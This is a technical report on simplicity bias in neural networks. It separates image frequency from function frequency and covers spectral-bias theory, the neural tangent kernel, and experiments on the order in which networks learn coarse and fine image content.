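# Simplicity bias and image frequencies: what neural networks learn first

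## Two meanings of frequency, and what it means to learn something first

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training adjusts them until the function's outputs match a set of labelled examples. Many settings of the weights would usually match the examples equally well, but training tends to end at simple functions, and to fit simple patterns before complex ones along the way. Researchers call this simplicity bias. They use it to explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still work on new data, and also why they sometimes fail. For example, a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds can score well by relying on the water in the background, and then misclassify a duck on a lawn.

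Photographs are a natural place to study simplicity bias, since any image splits into a coarse part (the layout of light and dark) and a fine part (fur, grain, sharp edges). Some published work supports the obvious guess that networks learn the coarse part first, and some contradicts it. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because "frequency" has two meanings in this literature and "learned first" can refer to at least three different measurements.

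### The frequencies of an image

Fourier analysis rewrites a signal as a weighted sum of waves. *Notes on Fourier Analysis* (Fleet and Jepson, 2005) describes this as a change of basis, which means that it expresses the same information in different coordinates.

Take one row of eight pixels with brightness 15, 9, 7, 9, 15, 9, 7, 9. The discrete Fourier transform turns these eight numbers $x_0, \dots, x_7$ into eight coefficients,

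$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{7} x_n \, e^{-2\pi i k n/8}, \qquad k = 0, \dots, 7,$$

and each coefficient measures how strongly the row overlaps with a wave that completes $k$ cycles from one end to the other. For this row $X_0 = 80$, $X_2 = X_6 = 16$, $X_4 = 8$, and the rest are zero. $X_0$ is the plain sum, eight times the mean of 10. $X_2$ and $X_6$ belong together: because pixel values are real numbers, the coefficient at $8-k$ always mirrors the one at $k$, and the pair describes a single two-cycle wave that swings 4 above and 4 below the mean. $X_4$ is the fastest wave that eight pixels can hold, alternating between +1 and −1. Add the mean and the two waves and the original row comes back.

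Shifting the pattern one pixel to the right gives 9, 15, 9, 7 and so on. $X_2$ becomes $-16i$ and $X_4$ becomes $-8$. The size of a coefficient is its amplitude, the strength of the wave. Its angle in the complex plane is its phase, which gives the positions of the crests. The shift changed the phases of $X_2$ and $X_4$ but not their amplitudes.

A low-pass filter keeps the coefficients up to a cut-off frequency, sets the others to zero and transforms back. With the cut-off at two cycles, the example row becomes 14, 10, 6, 10, repeated. The matching high-pass filter keeps the coefficients that the low-pass filter removes, which here gives 1, −1, 1, −1, repeated. Power is squared amplitude. Excluding the mean, 89% of this row's power is at two cycles and 11% is at four.

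An image of 32 by 32 pixels works the same way with two indices, $u$ for cycles across and $v$ for cycles down. Its 1,024 pixels give 1,024 coefficients. By convention the mean goes in the centre of the spectrum, so the distance from the centre, $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$, measures how fine a stripe pattern is, whatever its direction. That distance is the image frequency, and a frequency band is usually a ring around the centre.

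Authors draw the rings differently, so a claim about high frequencies means little without its cut-off. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, call the inner 25% of the radius low, the outer 20% high and everything between them middle. If the radius is measured to the corner of the spectrum, the low band of a 32 by 32 image holds 97 of the 1,024 coefficients, and the high band holds just under 90, all of them towards the corners. The finest possible vertical stripes, 16 cycles across, then fall in the middle band. He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, use a square instead of a ring and choose its size at random, because they say nobody can specify precisely where "low" ends.

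In photographs of the natural world, amplitude falls roughly as one over frequency, and power as one over frequency squared. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) dates the first reports of this pattern to 1987 and gives one explanation, that photographs are collages of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law. The exponent varies between collections of photographs. *The Shape of Events* (2026) puts the exponent for power at 2.46 on ImageNet, the large set of labelled photographs behind much of this research, which is a steeper fall than the textbook value of 2.

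Fine detail holds more of an image's power than the law might suggest, because an image has many more fine waves than coarse ones. A ring of frequencies contains more waves as its radius grows. At an exponent of exactly 2, a single 16-cycle wave has on average 1/256 of the power of a single one-cycle wave, but the greater number of fine waves offsets this, so each doubling of frequency (2 to 4 cycles, 4 to 8, 8 to 16) holds the same total power. At 2.46, each doubling holds about 27% less than the one before. *Beyond Compression* (2026), a study of what vision models encode about each band, therefore spaces its twelve rings logarithmically, since equal-width rings would leave very little signal in the outer ones.

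Describing an image by its frequencies also requires their phases, not just their amplitudes. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) repeat a classic demonstration with photographs of a bird and a snake. They combine the phases of one with the amplitudes of the other, and each hybrid looks like a noisy version of the picture that supplied the phases. A plot of power against frequency omits the phases, so it leaves out most of what a person would recognise.

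### The frequency of a function

So far, frequency has been a property of a picture. A classifier is a function that takes in all 1,024 pixel values and returns a label, and this function has frequencies too. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) distinguish the two kinds in *Frequency Principle*. Image frequency is the rate at which brightness changes from one pixel to its neighbours. Response frequency, which this report calls function frequency, is the rate at which the output changes as the brightness of a pixel changes. Their standard example of a high-frequency function is parity, which returns whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, so flipping any single bit changes the answer.

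Two invented labelling rules show how far apart the two quantities can be.

The first rule labels an image "yes" if its even-numbered columns are brighter in total than its odd-numbered columns. The label is the sign of the image's overlap with the finest vertical stripes that the pixel grid allows, so the image frequency is close to the highest possible. As a function, though, the rule is about as smooth as a yes-or-no rule can be, because the label changes at most once when any image is gradually blended into any other.

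The second rule labels an image "yes" if its average brightness, on the usual scale from 0 to 255 and rounded down, is even. The label depends only on the mean, which is image frequency zero. But it flips 255 times as a black image fades slowly to white. Brightening every pixel by one grey level, a change no viewer would notice, reverses the label.

Applying a low-pass filter that removes the finest stripes from the images makes the column rule unlearnable, because every overlap becomes exactly zero, but the brightness rule can still be learned even if the filter leaves only the mean. Smoothing the function, by averaging its answers over nearby images, has the opposite effect. It leaves the column rule almost unchanged but turns the brightness rule into an even mixture of yes and no.

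Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, put both quantities into one formula. They perturb the training labels by

$$S(X) = \alpha\,\bigl(1 + \sin(2\pi f \,\langle X, F_k\rangle)\bigr),$$

where $X$ is the image, $F_k$ is a wave pattern of image frequency $k$, and $\langle X, F_k\rangle$ is the overlap between them. The number $k$ selects the pattern that matters and the number $f$ sets how fast the label oscillates as the overlap grows, and an experimenter can turn either without touching the other. (Their measurements belong with the studies of training on natural images.)

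Spectral bias, also known as the frequency principle, is the tendency of networks to fit the low-frequency parts of the target function $f$ before the high-frequency parts. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a network learning $\sin(x) + \sin(2x)$ first comes close to $\sin(x)$ and only later picks up $\sin(2x)$. For the invented rules, spectral bias predicts that a network will learn the column rule quickly and the brightness rule slowly or never, the reverse of "coarse before fine".

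Papers on images do not always keep the two frequencies apart. He and colleagues complain that this confusion is widespread and argue that low-first holds only for function frequency. On their account, which image frequencies a network learns first depends on which ones dominate the dataset's statistics. They add that low frequencies often dominate in real photographs, so networks may still learn low image frequencies first, but for a different reason. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) draws the same distinction but asserts that low-first holds for both. *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026), a paper on image generation, starts from the spectral bias of target functions, then examines the spectra of generated pictures and finds too much low-frequency power and too little high-frequency power. Those spectra measure image frequency,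 not how rapidly the map from noise to picture varies.

The two kinds of frequency interact in natural data. Because of the power law, photographs differ from one another about sixteen times less along a 16-cycle wave than along a one-cycle wave. A network that has to separate two classes by the finer wave must therefore respond about sixteen times more steeply to get the same change in output. Spectral bias can thus lead to a preference for coarse image content, but this effect depends on the scale of the data, and an experimenter can remove it by rescaling the images.

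### What counts as simple

"Simple" also has several definitions. The oldest is linearity, which is how close the boundary between the classes comes to a flat plane. Another measure is the number of flat pieces in the function a network computes. It applies to the many networks that use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, because these networks compute functions made of flat pieces. *Neural Redshift* (2024) uses function frequency, the average of the frequencies in a function's Fourier spectrum, weighted by their coefficients.

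Other measures of complexity are based on the data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise work in which networks learn class averages first, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and only later statistics that involve three or more inputs. A rule's complexity is then the order of the statistics it needs, meaning the number of inputs they involve together. For image patches, this measure is related to the Fourier description because, according to Ricci and colleagues, the amplitudes determine the pairwise correlations and the phases contain all the higher-order information.

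Description length is the size of the shortest program that computes the function. No algorithm can find that size in general, so researchers instead compress the function's outputs, often with the Lempel-Ziv method, and measure the compressed length. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) acknowledges that this length depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, even though that order isn't part of the function.

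The two invented rules score as follows.

| Measure | Column rule | Brightness rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity of the boundary | One flat plane | 255 parallel planes |
| Linear pieces before the final yes or no | One | At least 255 |
| Function frequency | Low | About 128 cycles from black to white |
| Order of statistics | Class averages differ | Averages and pairwise correlations nearly match |
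| Description length | One line of code | One line of code |

Both rules are trivial by description length, but the brightness rule is near the complex end by the other measures. Parity is also trivial by description length and complex by the other measures.

The disagreement also appears in trained models. Chang and colleagues took CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, and replaced the sharp-cornered ReLU in its image network with increasingly smooth versions, which should make the network simpler. For the ResNet-50 version, an existing measure, based on how much the output fluctuates as one image blends into another, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32, while their own measure rose from 1.59 to 2.42. Their measure divides the model's sensitivity to low image frequencies by its sensitivity to high ones, so a model that relies more on coarse image content counts as simpler by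 definition. A linear classifier that read a single wave in the high band would score zero, the most complex score possible. The measure may well be useful for comparing versions of CLIP, but it cannot serve as evidence that simple functions use low image frequencies, because that assumption is built into it.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that different complexity measures do correlate well in the small setting of Boolean functions, where inputs and outputs are all zeros and ones. There is no such assurance for images. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, describe "several inequivalent notions of simplicity", and Biderman and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the spectral and statistical kinds share an origin.

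The source of the bias is just as unsettled. Networks with random, untrained weights already tend to compute simple functions, so the architecture contributes something before training begins. How much of this tendency survives depends on how the network is trained. Das and colleagues trained a small image network, ResNet-9, on the 32 by 32 photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, changing only the size of the random starting weights moved accuracy on new images from 85.0% down to 58.6%, even though every setting fitted at least 99.5% of the training images. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps, the gap shrank to 4.3 points. All of these runs used the same data and architecture, so those two factors do not by themselves determine which function the network learns.

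### Cues, and three questions about them

Researchers who study what networks learn usually describe the data in terms of cues, which are properties of the input that help predict the label. A cue's predictivity is how reliably it predicts the label. For example, if the even columns are brighter in 95 of every 100 cat pictures and darker in 95 of every 100 dog pictures, the column cue is right 95% of the time. A cue's availability is how easily a network can extract it, regardless of its predictivity. Experiments with competing cues make this idea formal.

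*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on in-distribution data (test images drawn like the training images) but fails on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training images. A frequency shortcut is one in which a model recognises a class by a small set of image frequencies. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) gives an example in which a model confidently labels a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra.

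Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a toy task. Their training images show either a star, always at the top right or bottom left, or a moon, always at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each separate the classes, since the moons are smaller. A small fully connected network does very well on new images of the same kind, but its accuracy falls to chance when the stars and moons appear in other places, so it had used location. The first test couldn't reveal this because a network using any of the three features would do well on it.

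Someone who asks which of those cues the network "prefers" might be asking any of three things.

Learning a cue first can mean learning it earliest in training. To measure this, the experimenter saves copies of the network during training and tests each copy on images in which one cue still predicts the label and the others are scrambled. This gives an accuracy curve for each cue, and the cue whose curve rises above chance at the earliest step was learned first.

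"Learned first" can also refer to the cue the finished model relies on, regardless of how training went. To find that cue, an experimenter can build images in which the cues conflict, such as a star in a moon's usual position, and count how often the model's answers match each cue. The experimenter can also scramble one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy drops.

Another question is which cue the network could use if no other were present. Answering it requires new training runs, each on data where only one cue predicts the label, and recording the final accuracy and the number of images needed to reach it. A network's architecture can also rule out a cue. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not use the location shortcut, because it applies the same small filters at every position.

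What a network learns first, what it relies on after training, and what it is able to learn can all differ. Early learning can leave traces that the finished model does not depend on. Biderman and colleagues recount that neurons that respond to a single class turned out to be left over from early training and to harm the final model, though they were once thought central to how image networks work. A model may also be able to learn from features it barely uses. If it keeps its accuracy after a filter removes the high frequencies from its test images, that is evidence about what it uses, but it might still have been able to learn the task from high frequencies alone.

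Reliance can even change while the cues stay the same. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model an idealised learner that picks the rule with the smallest total cost in bits,

$$\text{cost} = L + N \cdot D,$$

where $L$ is the length of the rule, $N$ the number of training images and $D$ the number of bits the rule wastes on each label by predicting imperfectly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a rule based on a coarse cue takes 100 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per label, and that a rule based on a fine cue takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. The coarse rule is cheaper up to 2,500 images and the fine rule beyond that. Neither cue has become more predictive or easier to extract in the meantime, so a statement about which cue a model relies on is incomplete without the size of the training set.

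What a network learns first and what it ends up using can also have different causes. In *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) found that the dataset's power at each frequency mainly affected the order in which networks learned the frequencies, while the consistency of the images within a class mainly affected how well the features at each frequency told the classes apart. Changing the spectrum of the training images could therefore shift what a network learns first while barely changing what it ends up using.

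## Theory and curve-fitting experiments on smooth functions

The clearest evidence for spectral bias comes from networks that take in one number and return one number. An experimenter can plot the function such a network has learned and compute its Fourier transform at any stage of training to see which frequencies it has fitted. The mathematics is also easier, and it yields a formula for how fast a network learns each frequency. The same formula, applied to an even simpler model, gives a separate reason why the coarse content of photographs is learned first.

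### Fitting a sum of sine waves

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, built a target curve by adding ten sine waves with random phases and frequencies of 5, 10, 15, ..., 50 cycles between 0 and 1. They sampled the curve at 200 evenly spaced points and trained a six-layer ReLU network, 256 units wide, to reproduce it. They trained for 80,000 steps of Adam, using all 200 points at every step, so random batches could not affect the result. Every 100 steps, they took the Fourier transform of the network's output and divided its amplitude at each of the ten frequencies by the target's amplitude there. A ratio of 1 means the network reproduces that wave at full amplitude.

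When all ten waves had the same amplitude, the ratios rose in order of frequency, with the slowest wave first. Rahaman and colleagues then made the amplitudes increase with frequency, from 0.1 for the 5-cycle wave to 1 for the 50-cycle wave. The network still learned the slow waves first, although the fastest wave now accounted for 100 times as much squared error as the slowest. A learner that removed the largest errors first would have started with the fastest wave.

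Rahaman and colleagues also tested how well each wave in a trained network's output survives small changes to the weights. After fitting a similar curve, they shifted all the weights by a small fixed distance in a random direction, measured the spectrum again, and averaged over 100 directions. The fast waves lost much more of their amplitude than the slow ones. They conclude that the weights must be finely tuned to one another to produce rapid oscillations, and that only a small volume of weight space meets this condition. If that is right, the architecture accounts for part of the bias, because most weight settings near a solution keep the slow waves and lose the fast ones.

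Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, found the same order and called it the frequency principle. Rahaman and colleagues credit the work as concurrent and independent. The main curve they fitted was $\sin(x) + 2\sin(3x) + 3\sin(5x)$, rounded to multiples of 2, which turned it into steps. The network used tanh units, which follow a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of ReLU. Here too, the highest-frequency wave had the largest amplitude, and the network fitted it last.

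The 2018 paper also reports that the low-to-high order depended on the size of the random starting weights. The order was clear when the weights were small, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or less. With a standard deviation of 10, the untrained network's output fluctuated wildly. Training made it pass through the data points, but the fluctuations between them remained, and the order was hard to see.

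In all these experiments the inputs lay along a straight line. Rahaman and colleagues next placed them on a closed curve in the plane, shaped like a flower with $L$ petals (a circle when $L = 0$). The target was again a sum of waves, now with 20 to 200 cycles per lap of the curve, and the network received the two coordinates of each point. With more petals, the network learned the high-frequency waves sooner, so the spectral bias was weaker.

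This is because the target's frequency along the curve differs from its frequency in the plane. On a flower-shaped curve with 20 petals, the distance from the centre rises and falls 20 times per lap. A network that returns this distance computes a function that varies slowly across the plane but completes 20 cycles along the curve. Photographs also fill only a thin and probably very crooked part of the space of possible pixel values. A label that changes often along a path through realistic photographs might therefore need only a slowly varying function of the pixels.

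### Why smooth errors shrink fastest

The standard explanation starts from how one training step changes the network's output. Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025) go through the four-step derivation in *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*.

Let $f(x)$ be the output for input $x$ and $\theta$ the list of all the weights. The loss is half the sum of squared errors over $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$. Gradient descent with a small learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights according to

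$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta f(x_i)\,\bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr).$$

By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x, x_i)\,\bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a weight change that raises the output at $x'$ also raises the output at $x$.

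In a finite-width network, $K$ changes during training because the gradients depend on the weights. As the network gets wider, each weight has to move less to fit the data, and in the limit of infinite width $K$ keeps its initial value. The vector $e$ of errors on the $n$ training examples then follows the linear equation $de/dt = -\eta K e$, where $K$ is a fixed $n \times n$ matrix.

The last step is to split $e$ into eigenvectors of $K$. These are patterns of error that $K$ leaves unchanged except for multiplying them by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$. (For a pattern over all possible inputs, the term is eigenfunction.) The amount $c_j$ of each pattern shrinks independently of the others:

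$$c_j(t) = c_j(0)\, e^{-\eta \lambda_j t}.$$

A pattern shrinks to 5% of its initial size in a time of about $3/(\eta\lambda_j)$. The initial size $c_j(0)$ doesn't affect the rate, which agrees with Rahaman and colleagues' finding that a larger amplitude did not make the network learn a wave earlier relative to the others.

Smooth patterns have the large eigenvalues because $K$ is largest for inputs that are close together. Multiplying the errors by $K$ replaces the error at each point with a weighted sum of the errors around it. The terms in this sum add up if the error is positive across a region, but they nearly cancel if it alternates in sign from one point to the next, so the network barely corrects an alternating error at each step.

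Xu, Zhang and Cai give a second explanation, which does not depend on infinite width. A network's output is a sum of the outputs of its units, so its spectrum depends on theirs. Their formula for the Fourier transform of a tanh unit gives a unit with an input weight of 1 about 560 times as much amplitude at frequency 1 as at frequency 5, and a unit with an input weight of 10 only 5.5 times as much. The same factor appears in the gradient, so errors at low frequencies dominate the training of small weights. This also explains why large starting weights obscured the order in the 2018 experiments.

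### Circles, spheres and uneven data

To turn the kernel formula into learning times, one needs the eigenvalues. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated them exactly for a two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer trains and the inputs are spread evenly around a circle. The eigenfunctions are then sine and cosine waves around the circle. For waves with $k$ cycles, where $k$ is 2 or more,

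$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{\pi^2 k^2}\ \ (k \text{ odd}), \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{k^2+1}{\pi^2 (k^2-1)^2}\ \ (k \text{ even}).$$

Both expressions fall as $1/k^2$ when $k$ is large, so doubling the frequency makes learning take four times as long. For points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, the time grows roughly as $k^3$.

Basri and colleagues checked these rates by training networks on one wave at a time until the error fell to 5% of its initial value. Their tests included deep networks that the calculation does not cover, as well as the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use.

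| Inputs and network | Exponent from theory | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, two layers | 2 | 1.94 |
| Circle, five hidden layers | 2 | 1.94 |
| Circle, ten hidden layers with skip connections | 2 | 2.11 |
| Circle, cross-entropy loss | 2 | 2.34 |
| Sphere, two layers | 3 | 2.87 |
| Sphere, ten hidden layers with skip connections | 3 | 3.13 |

The agreement is impressive for a theory that assumes enormous width, since the deep networks had only 256 units per layer.

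The calculation also revealed an exception to the rule that networks learn low frequencies first. Earlier theoretical work had left out bias terms, the constants that a network adds before each ReLU. Basri and colleagues show that without them a two-layer network cannot represent any odd frequency above 1. A ReLU unit without a bias computes $\max(0, w\cdot x)$, which equals half of $w\cdot x$ plus half of $|w\cdot x|$. On the circle, $w\cdot x$ is a wave with one cycle. Its absolute value is the same at opposite points of the circle, so it contains only even frequencies. No sum of such units can therefore produce $\cos 3\theta$, although $\cos 4\theta$, which has a higher frequency, poses no problem. When they fitted 51 samples of $\cos 3\theta$ with 2,000 of these units, the network matched every sample by combining even frequencies but was badly wrong between them. Adding bias terms lets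 the network represent the odd frequencies too.

Real data are also unevenly spread. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, divided the circle into arcs, each with its own density of training points. They found that the time to learn a wave on an arc is proportional to $k^2/p$, where $k$ is the wave's frequency and $p$ is the density on that arc. In an experiment with densities in the ratio 1:2:4, the learning speeds were in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89. A ten-cycle wave on the densest arc should therefore take as long to learn as a five-cycle wave on the sparsest. The network still learns slow waves first within each arc, but across the whole circle it can fit fast oscillations where data are plentiful before slow ones where data are scarce. If training is stopped early to avoid fitting noise, the network may already have fitted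 the noise in the dense regions.

Depth affects learning at low frequencies. In the 2020 calculations, kernels for deep and shallow networks had the same rates at high frequencies, but deep networks should learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5.

*Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that frequency bias also occurs with unevenly distributed data, without assuming a piecewise constant density. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks*, prove results for networks of many layers with general activation functions and a large class of losses. Such proofs can require extreme conditions. The proof for deep networks in the 2020 paper needs a width that grows with the 24th power of the number of training examples, so a thousand examples would need at least $10^{72}$ units, up to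 a constant. The experiments with ordinary networks are therefore better evidence than the proofs that the rates are relevant in practice.

### Coarse image content from a linear model

All of this concerns function frequency. The same exponential law can also make a model learn image frequencies in a particular order, even if the model has no built-in bias toward any of them.

A linear model can predict a label from a photograph by computing $\sum_k w_k a_k$, where $a_k$ is the photograph's overlap with wave $k$ and $w_k$ is an adjustable weight that starts at zero. Every function this model can compute is a flat plane, so none is smoother than another in the sense relevant to spectral bias. Describing the image by waves instead of pixels doesn't favour any frequency either. With suitable scaling, the Fourier transform is a rotation of the coordinates, and gradient descent from zero learns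 the same function in either set of coordinates.

If a shifted photograph is as likely as the original, the overlaps with different waves are uncorrelated across photographs, and each weight learns on its own. With a squared-error loss,

$$w_k(t) = w_k^*\left(1 - e^{-\eta \sigma_k^2 t}\right),$$

where $w_k^*$ is the weight's final value and $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of $a_k$ across the photographs.

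Amplitudes in natural images fall roughly as one over frequency. A wave of frequency 2 therefore has 8 times the amplitude of a wave of frequency 16 and 64 times the variance, so its weight converges 64 times faster. Even if the two waves predict the label equally well, the weight for frequency 16 has reached only 4.6% of its final value when the weight for frequency 2 has reached 95%. Having many more fine waves than coarse ones doesn't speed up their learning, because each weight learns at the rate of its own wave. *The Shape of Events* gives a steeper exponent of 2.46 for power on ImageNet, which would make the ratio of convergence speeds about 167 to one.

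The formula is another case of the kernel law. In a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the image itself, so the kernel $K(x,x')$ is the dot product $x\cdot x'$ of two images, and its eigenvalues are proportional to the variances of the data. The photographs therefore determine which patterns have large eigenvalues, whereas the shape of the ReLU network determined this for Basri and colleagues' evenly spread inputs. If every wave is rescaled to the same variance, called whitening, the model learns all the weights at the same speed. If the fine waves had the larger variance, the model would learn fine detail first.

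Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, prove a deeper version of this result. The principal components of a dataset are the directions along which its examples vary, ranked from most variance to least. Hacohen and Weinshall study deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU or other bend between them. If the layers are wide enough, the combined weight along component $j$ follows

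$$w_j(t) \approx r_j^{\,t}\, w_j(0) + \bigl(1 - r_j^{\,t}\bigr) w_j^*, \qquad r_j = 1 - \eta L d_j,$$

early in training, where $L$ is the number of layers and $d_j$ measures the data's variance along the component. Depth speeds up every component by the same factor and leaves the order alone. The order does not depend on the labels at all. For images whose statistics don't change when the picture shifts, the principal components are close to Fourier waves, so in photographs the components with the most variance are the coarse ones.

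In Hacohen and Weinshall's experiments, linear networks of moderate width followed this order on photographs of cats and dogs, and whitening the photographs removed it. Linear networks normally learn shuffled labels more slowly than real ones, which Hacohen and Weinshall explain by the low-variance components that shuffled labels require. On whitened images, the networks learned both at the same rate.

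For ordinary convolutional networks, the evidence is indirect but fairly strong. Hacohen and Weinshall trained 100 small networks of the VGG type, a standard convolutional design, on five classes of small mammals. During training, they tested the networks on images reduced to the first 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components. With 1 or 10 components, accuracy peaked after a few epochs (passes through the training set) and then fell. With 100 or 1,000, it kept rising for longer. This suggests that the networks relied more on the few components with the most variance early in training than they did later. The order in which convolutional networks learned individual images also had a correlation of 0.85 with the order in linear networks.

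Whitening had a smaller effect on the convolutional networks than on the linear ones. Separately trained copies of VGG-19 learned the images of CIFAR-10 in much the same order, and most of that agreement remained on whitened images. It fell by about half only among the 20% of images that the networks learned fastest. The variance of the data seems to control only the start of training. Hacohen and Weinshall suggest that spectral bias may be part of what controls the rest.

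### Changing the order

The Jacobi method, a classical procedure for solving equations by repeated correction, fits high frequencies first, so not all iterative methods start with low ones. In their 2019 paper, Xu and colleagues compared it with a neural network on the same differential equation, and the two fit the frequencies in opposite orders. Changing the loss can help a network fit high frequencies. Differentiating a wave of frequency $k$ multiplies its amplitude by $k$, so a loss that compares slopes as well as values gives more weight to errors at high frequencies.

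The activation function matters more. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) replaces ReLU with a "Hat" function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there. A ReLU unit stays on for all inputs beyond its threshold, so neighbouring units overlap almost completely, and the network can produce rapid oscillations only by precisely balancing large positive and negative weights. A hat overlaps only with the hats near it. For a simplified network with $n$ units on a line, the paper proves that the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as $n^4$ with ReLU, reaching around a hundred million at 100 units, but stays bounded with suitably scaled hats.

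They then repeated Rahaman and colleagues' ten-wave experiment. The ReLU network still had a loss of about $10^{-3}$ after 80,000 epochs, while the Hat networks reached $10^{-22}$ after 800, without visibly learning the slow waves first. But the Hat networks also had different learning rates and a wider range of starting weights, and large starting weights alone can make this order less clear. The theorem holds the other settings fixed, so it better supports the claim that the activation is responsible.

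Hong and colleagues also fitted a single grey-scale picture, using networks that took a pixel's position as input and returned its brightness. The picture is then the function being learned, so image frequency and function frequency are the same. The ReLU network produced a blurred picture and the Hat network a sharp one. The ReLU network therefore learned coarse image content before fine, but this result does not carry over to classifiers, which take whole images as input.

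The optimiser can also change the order. Muon is a recent optimiser used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Most of a network's weights form matrices, and a gradient step for a matrix is usually much larger in some directions than in others. Muon makes the step approximately equal in every direction where the gradient is not zero. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analyse spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of Muon that makes the step exactly equal in these directions and has no momentum. They credit the theorem for linear networks to earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues.

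In a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights, ordinary gradient descent learns the components of the task one after another, and a component of strength $s$ takes a time proportional to $1/s$. Under spectral gradient descent, all components grow at the same speed. Each layer's contribution grows linearly with time, so their product grows as time squared, and a component is complete after a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. For components of strength 9 and 1, gradient descent learns the strong one in a ninth of the time it takes to learn the weak one. Spectral gradient descent learns the weak one in a third of the time it takes to learn the strong one, because the weak one has a smaller final value to reach.

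In this result, a direction's strength depends on how the inputs vary together with the labels, whereas the learning order Hacohen and Weinshall describe depends on the inputs alone. The 64-to-1 figure therefore doesn't carry over directly. But Muon removes the general mechanism by which a strong direction gets learned first, so an image classifier trained with it may have less of a tendency to learn coarse structure before fine detail.

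Dragutinović and colleagues tested full Muon on a convolutional network with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to each training image, whose position indicated the digit. With stochastic gradient descent, the network relied on the handwriting alone for longer, and it remained the stronger cue. With Muon, the network began to use the pixel earlier and ended up relying on it more. When they strengthened the misleading cue by making the pixel brighter, the advantage reversed, and Muon kept more of its accuracy on digits without the pixel.

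### Predictions for image classifiers

Spectral bias and the variance of the data both favour coarse content in photographs, so a network learning that content first does not show which is the cause. The column rule from the previous section, a smooth function of the finest stripes in the image, distinguishes the two explanations. Under both theories, a network can learn the rule quickly on data with equal variance in every direction. On photographs, the linear model learns it very slowly because photographs hardly vary along those stripes. Whitening the images should make the rule easy again, and if networks still learn coarse content first after whitening, the variance of the data cannot be the whole cause.

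Some tests on image datasets address function frequency alone. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to tell two MNIST digits apart after adding wave-like noise to the labels, $\sin(k\lVert x\rVert)$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the overall size of the image's pixel values. Low-frequency noise hurt performance on clean validation data. High-frequency noise of the same strength did little harm to the network's best score, which came early in training, before it had fitted the noise.

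In a 2019 paper, Xu and colleagues measured the order in which networks learn frequencies on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They projected each image onto the first principal component of the data and tracked how well the network's output matched the labels at each frequency along that direction. Low frequencies converged first. They also smoothed the labels by averaging over similar images, and found that networks including VGG-16 fitted the smooth part faster than the remainder. These are good tests of spectral bias, but the first principal component of photographs is a coarse pattern, so the projection test measures function frequency only along that pattern and cannot show when a network learns fine image detail.

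The least certain part of the theory is what "smooth" means for a trained classifier. The kernel derivation treats $K$ as fixed, so it measures smoothness in pixel space, but real networks change their internal features as they learn. Hacohen and Weinshall scored each image by how many of its nearest neighbours shared its class, reasoning that a smooth function can classify an image whose neighbours belong to the same class. When they chose neighbours by raw pixels, the score had almost no correlation with learning order on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. The correlation was substantial on every dataset they tried when they instead chose neighbours by the trained network's last hidden layer. The network's output is smooth in a space that the network learns during training, and the kernel formula does not predict which image frequencies will shape that space.

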